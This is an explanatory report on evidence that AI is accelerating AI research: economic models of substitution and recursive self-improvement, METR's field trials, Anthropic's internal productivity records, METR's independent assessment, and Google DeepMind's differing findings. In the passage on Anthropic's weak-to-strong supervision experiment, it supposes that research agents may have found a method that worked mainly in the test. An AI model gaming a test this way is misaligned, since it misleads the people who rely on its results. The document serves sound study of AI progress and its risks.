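Under Amdahl's law, that increase should have been impossible. If every project needs code and other work in a fixed ratio, and the other work used to take half the time, even instant coding would at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. Either the ratio isn't fixed, or the company is producing a lot of code that its research doesn't need.

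Economists measure how flexible such a ratio is with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, the ratio of coding to other work rises by about σ%. When σ is 0, the ratio is fixed, as with bicycles and wheels. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other.

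In the simplest case σ is 1, and the formula is:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half and assumed that AI doesn't help with the other work at all. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research per person. He also tried other values of σ:

| σ | Coding speed-up needed to explain 8 times as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Research per person |
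|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have become enormously faster to produce all that code, and they have much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. These two effects cancel when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because lower values would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend hardly any time coding.

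The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa chose partly by asking people what seemed reasonable. The same formula gives 1.9 times as much research if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 5.3 times as much if they used to spend 80%. He says he is very unsure of this share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

He also assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, but it may be worth less. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code where a mistake would be serious. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the middle of that range, the estimate falls to about 2.

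Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. People may also write more code than their research needs because coding with AI is fun. Taking all this into account, Kwa's central guess is that each person does about 2.5 times as much research, though others at METR disagree. It isn't clear whether this guess is too high or too low, since AI surely also gives some help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

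### Chips for experiments

A company whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done doesn't progress 2.5 times as fast, because it also needs computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research and development = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With no extra computing power, making each researcher 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8. To double the pace, each researcher would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. This may be why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace, even if its researchers were already more than twice as productive.

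Other estimates are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, whereas Greenblatt's formula gives 2.1. The same paper puts the actual speed-up of labour at Anthropic at about 1.55 times, with low confidence. People who study this therefore disagree about both how much more work researchers do and how much that work contributes to progress.

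The exponents in Greenblatt's formula also assume that σ between labour and computing power is 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure σ using figures on wages, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, computing power must be a good substitute for people.

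Whitfill and Wu analysed the same data with two models and got opposite answers. The first treats computing power as the input. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, a company that couldn't get more chips could compensate with more or better researchers to choose and design experiments more carefully.

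The second model counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments instead of switching to more staff. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

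The two models therefore differ in what they assume a researcher needs from a computer. The first is closer to the truth if small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, and the second is closer if researchers can learn what they need only from large runs. TasteVal gave AI models and experts 40 hours on a single chip, so all its experiments were too small to test which assumption is right.

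The data are also too limited to settle the question. They cover only 27 company-years, and the staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. Any constant fraction would give the same estimates, but both could be wrong if the fraction changed over time. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run.

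Even the first result depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that labour and computing power are complements rather than substitutes.

Research could speed up a lot even if labour and computing power are complements. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83. With today's computing power, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the same kind of formula gives a limit of only 2 times when σ is 0.5. Nobody has measured σ well, and a modest change in it can make the difference between a doubling in speed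 and something like an intelligence explosion.

### When progress would sustain itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether recursive self-improvement could keep accelerating through better software, with no new chips. In their model, the answer depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If a new training method needs half as much computing power to produce an equally good model, software efficiency has doubled.

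Once AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Let A be software efficiency. A common model of research, which the economist Charles Jones developed for whole economies, then gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β), and r = λ / β

λ is how much extra researchers add at any one time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β, which is unrelated to Kwa's β, is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 2, r is 0.5, and progress slows by half each time efficiency doubles. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, and each doubling makes progress about 41% faster. The threshold is r = 1. Above it, progress keeps accelerating, while below it the extra AI researchers can't keep up with the increasing difficulty of the work.

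Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were wide. They also estimated it from figures for OpenAI since late 2022. There r is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, where computing power counts for two-thirds of the effort and staff for one-third:

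r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is so close to 1 that a small error in any of the figures could change the conclusion, and Ho and Whitfill think the errors may be large. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as adding a layer's input to its output, which came to language models largely from computer vision. Counting one company's staff leaves out academics whose work the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so the true r could be higher than they estimated. They also had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume it was constant.

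They have doubts about the model too. Jones's inputs grow by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model allows an infinite number of researchers to make infinite progress in five minutes, although real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. It also treats better AI as more researchers of the same quality, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve smarter researchers.

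The need for computing power makes the condition harder to meet. If σ is 1 and computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, fixing the number of chips cuts the effective returns to a third. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then fall below 1. If σ is below 1, a self-sustaining explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

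Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid some of these problems by asking what one extra point of AI ability does. They measure ability by Epoch AI's general index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By their rough figures, research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling each year, so they set r to 1. They estimate that making software about 15% more efficient adds one point of ability. Progress therefore accelerates only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort, which makes software about 15% more efficient, which adds another point, and so on.

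The estimate of the actual figure relies on Anthropic employees' own assessment that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the gain was about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points.

Nine percent is probably too high as an average, because employees tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and staff are only one part of research effort. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing. Their September calculation also predates METR's finding in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The gap is smaller than the five- to tenfold gap Naam estimated, so a moderate improvement in how much each new model helps could close it.

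Even then, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two stages and AI can improve only one of them. As the cost of that stage falls, the other comes to account for nearly all the cost of training, so further improvements to the first barely reduce the total, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts of the software also have a limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

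In a summary for METR (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also co-wrote the 2025 study of the four AI companies, and the new paper calls that study's findings on substitution inconclusive. The paper suggests that companies run experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

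### Brakes other than coding

Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open language models, doubts that equations like these describe how AI companies make progress. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 response to *AI 2027*, he argued that progress comes largely from finding better data, often by luck, and that coding is not what holds research back. While working on a model called Tülu 3, his team found, without any score to guide them, that a small set of examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics.

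Lambert also described research as messier than a search for higher scores. Researchers look through data, build intuitions, and sometimes start a large run on little more than a hunch. He thought AI would be good at rapid trial and error against a narrow measure, which makes a model slightly better but wouldn't have led anyone to attempt GPT-3. Companies are also always short of computing power and use most of it for fairly certain gains in the next model, so he doubted they would give billions of dollars' worth to automated researchers.

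A reader who expects an intelligence explosion replied below the essay that *AI 2027* doesn't rely on faster coding alone. *AI 2027* estimates that fully automated research engineering would make AI research about 5 times faster, though the reader thought 3 times was more likely. The forecast expects larger speedups later, from AI that is better than people at the whole job, including the messy parts. It assumes that people would need about five years to get from automated engineering to that kind of AI without AI's help. The reader guessed three to ten years, because the field went from early image recognition to GPT-4 in about a decade, though with a great deal of extra computing power.

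On the shortage of chips, the reader argued that successful automated researchers would save a company more computing power than they used, by speeding up the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. That cost was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 each year. This is a good answer if the returns to research are high, but the estimates of r leave that uncertain.

Lambert replied on Interconnects that he didn't accept the factor of 5. He thinks that computing power, not ability, multiplies research speed, and that gains in coding don't make models much better at scientific reasoning or intuition. The claim about reasoning and intuition looks weaker now than in 2025, because the best models have since matched or beaten strong researchers at choosing experiments on TasteVal, though only on small problems with a score to aim for. Whitfill and Wu's second model supports his claim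 about computing power, but their first contradicts it.

By 2026 Lambert had accepted that AI is transforming research engineering. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that an explosion would require AI to keep producing better AI, each generation to improve by more than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, because adding agents and computing power to a problem also adds repetition and waste. Models would then be central to building their successors, but progress would be closer to linear than exponential.

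## Company records, field trials and surveys

Formal models of research depend on how much more people get done when they use AI, and that figure has to come from real work. The most reliable way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which chance determines when people can use AI. Any large difference in the results is then probably due to the AI.

### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

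*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial run for METR. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in established open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

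The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models were much weaker and people who have worked on a project for five years need less help with it than most. Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model of that period, a time horizon of about an hour and a half. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the actual result matters more today, because much of the evidence from AI companies is people's estimates of their own productivity. Kwa replies that some of the gap came from the developers' inexperience with AI, whereas Anthropic's staff are experienced with it.

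METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, ten from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 times |
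| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 times |

Both later intervals include zero effect. But METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another never finished any of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

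Measuring how long each task took had become harder too, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. Some also chose different kinds of tasks, or wrote more tests and documentation, when they could use AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates how much the missing tasks and developers could change the measured speed-up. METR's data show a speed-up of about 6% overall. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, with assumptions that deliberately favour large gains, raises this to about 20%. That is still far below the multiples that people at AI companies report, although the experiment involved older models and a different kind of work.

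METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same set task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part, because it gets harder to find people who will work without AI as it becomes more useful.

### What Anthropic's records count

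AI companies don't need volunteers to find out how their own staff work, because they already have the records. Anthropic has published more of these than most:

| Measure | Figures |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 |
| Merged code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | 2.5 times in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026, 8 times in the second quarter of 2026 |
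| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months |
| Employees' estimates of their own output with AI | Median of about 4 times in March 2026 |

The share of code written by Claude is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it can be high even when engineers work no faster. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. Now Claude writes 80 of them and she writes 20, but she spends all the time she saves directing and checking Claude. Claude's share is 80%, yet she still produces 100 lines a day. The share is good evidence that Claude can code, since it shows that engineers trust Claude with most of the writing.

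Output per person comes closer to measuring a speed-up, though Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Output per engineer was flat for four years, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. This timing makes AI the obvious explanation. Kwa, who worked out what the increase might mean for research, argues that wordier code can't explain most of the later growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

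The definition of a contributor could also affect the figure. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months, so the average would fall if salespeople started writing a little code, and rise if occasional contributors stopped. Kwa thinks neither effect is likely to be large.

Deciding what to compare the extra work with is harder. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for four years, so the company gained only what the fixes are worth, which could be much less than the value of four years of work.

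Anthropic avoided this problem in its March poll of 130 research staff by asking about projects they would have worked on anyway. It still expects the true gain was somewhat lower than the median answer of four times. According to Kwa, a wider range of engineers and researchers reported a gain of about two times in a METR survey. METR (2026) asks about speed and value separately in its survey on AI use. It calls surveys useful but flawed, since people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities.

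METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, such as its own tests. People's difficulty in judging their own productivity weakens both the February argument and Anthropic's use of staff opinion in the spring to show how much AI already did.

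The success rate on open-ended tasks has a different weakness. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and it counts the session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Users don't correct mistakes they don't notice, so some failures probably count as successes. The rise in the success rate over six months is stronger evidence than the rate itself, unless the mistakes also became harder to notice.

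OpenAI's own measure is the number of agent workdays per human workday. It shows how heavily the company uses agents, but it counts a day spent on a failed attempt the same as a day spent on a useful one. A team that runs ten agents on the same problem and keeps only the best answer adds ten times as many agent workdays as a team that runs one.

### Claude's part in research

Code is only part of AI research, so the share of research that Claude leads would be more relevant to the gateway argument. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

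Such a measure depends on what counts as leading. If a researcher picks the question and Claude plans and runs every experiment, either could count as leading. The extrapolation also assumes that Claude will take over the last and hardest parts as quickly as it took over the earlier ones.

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task is research engineering with a fixed goal and an automatic check, the kind of work models do best.

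In another experiment, agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how far it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products, so the agents may have found something that worked mainly in the test.

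Anthropic also tested whether Claude could help researchers avoid wrong turns. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

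Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. The improvement between the two models is better evidence, because both were tested on the same moments.

In April 2026 Anthropic described its speed-up as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This description fits the weak reading of the gateway argument, in which AI helps with the work while people still decide its direction, but it doesn't show how much faster AI itself was improving.

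### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure that. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *Bot Mutiny's METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay for the assessment.

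The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of ability. METR compared how quickly scores on it had risen before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

METR's estimate is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That would mean Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

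When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the speed-up is not real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make Anthropic's scores a better guide to real ability.

A single jump in the trend would suggest that Anthropic had built one unusually good model, while a steeper slope would suggest that progress had become faster. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at the public models can argue that the trend jumped with Mythos and did not otherwise change. METR also had scores for unreleased models. These scores kept rising after the jump, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

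In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) made a rough check of this by redrawing METR's graph in several ways, and found that a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits the data well. Two of the unreleased models appear to be versions of models Anthropic had already released, so they add less information than two separate models would. On this reading, progress accelerated, but by less than METR's main figure suggests.

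### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer:

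1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The 80% is the weakest part of this calculation because it is a judgement, not a measurement. A new training method can apparently also almost double the pace of progress by itself. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI did little AI research. That was roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR's comparison begins in March 2024, so it doesn't count that acceleration again, but something similar could have happened since.

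Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that either explanation for the speed-up should change people's views. If AI caused it, better models add more to research than he had thought. If it didn't, AI had become easier to improve. He thinks some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvement easier.

Davidson also argues that the result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will limit progress, since progress roughly doubled in speed before any shortage stopped it. This counts against Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can run more large experiments. But companies' computing power was still growing, tripling each year according to Kwa, so the result shows that AI can add to progress while computing power grows, but not what would happen if that growth stopped.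 Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow progress later.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. However, AI couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers told METR only of "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

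### The missing evidence

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version therefore relies heavily on benchmark scores, which mostly reflect well-specified tasks and are a poor guide to messier work. The case METR saw may be stronger than the public one.

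METR disclosed several things that might affect how much people trust it. One team member had been offered a job at Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

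The assessment still corrected the company's public account. In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. Anthropic thought, however, that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

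The difference between slightly below 2 and slightly above 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and she thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR, in *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed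 from current ones.

### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. The news site Decrypt covered the findings in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

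AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the two companies may use it differently. At Google DeepMind, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If people have to be involved in that many changes, the time they have available limits how many the company can make. Anthropic hasn't published the same figure, but says its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often.

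Anthropic and Google DeepMind also measured progress with different indexes. Anthropic's speed-up is relative to its own past, which METR says may have been unusually slow. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that other companies have sped up less than Anthropic. If so, Anthropic would be the exception, and Google DeepMind's steady trend would be a slightly extreme version of a common pattern.

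Six weeks later, Google DeepMind seemed to contradict itself. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He meant the term in its loose sense, in which people can still take part. His remark might reflect new results since October, or he might have been speaking imprecisely.

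Both statements could also be true. If improvements to AI become harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep up the same pace. AI could supply that extra effort and be a major cause of the gains while the pace stays constant. In that case Google DeepMind's progress would have slowed without AI, but nobody can tell from the trend alone, because it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. METR's comparison with the past has the same limitation, and it could make AI's contribution at Anthropic look too small as well as too large.

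### What researchers report

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company staff see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know better, but they also work for organisations that have bet on automated research, alongside colleagues who believe in it.

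Experts disagreed in similar ways at a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *When AI Builds AI*, the resulting paper, Toner and colleagues concluded that an intelligence explosion might be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out. They also complained that evidence on automated research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's assessment has since improved on this by putting outsiders inside Anthropic, but the company still decided whether they could come in and what they could publish.

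*AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week could then do the same work in about 33, or about 1.2 times as fast. This is much closer to the results of the trials of open-source developers than to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, though the scientists do different work and probably have weaker tools.

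About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that faster work in the early stages moves the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking. Amdahl's law would predict this. In many sciences, testing means growing cells or building equipment, which AI does little to speed up. AI researchers can have agents write and run their tests, so their backlog depends more on how many chips they have and how quickly they can check the results.

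Anthropic expects code review to limit how fast it can develop AI if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company already uses Claude to review code, and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

### Evidence about cause

Randomised trials give the best evidence about cause, because chance decides who gets to use AI. But METR's trials tested older AI on individual tasks in open-source software, and neither gives much evidence about the pace of AI research in late 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic measured progress at a leading AI company and ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. Its evidence about cause is weaker, because it had no similar company working without AI for comparison.

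Records of output per person are the next strongest evidence. Output rose when agents improved, which suggests that AI helped, but these records measure code rather than progress. The share of code that AI writes is weaker evidence, because AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the company's pace, as happened at Google DeepMind. Surveys and polls rank below these records because people misjudge their own speed, and the interviews and the workshop mostly show what people expect.

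A company could get better evidence by giving a new model to a random half of its teams a month before the other half. The other teams would keep the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI, and the company would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. The company's existing records could show which teams finished more experiments and whether the results led to better models. The trial would measure how much each new model adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues need to know to say whether progress will keep accelerating.
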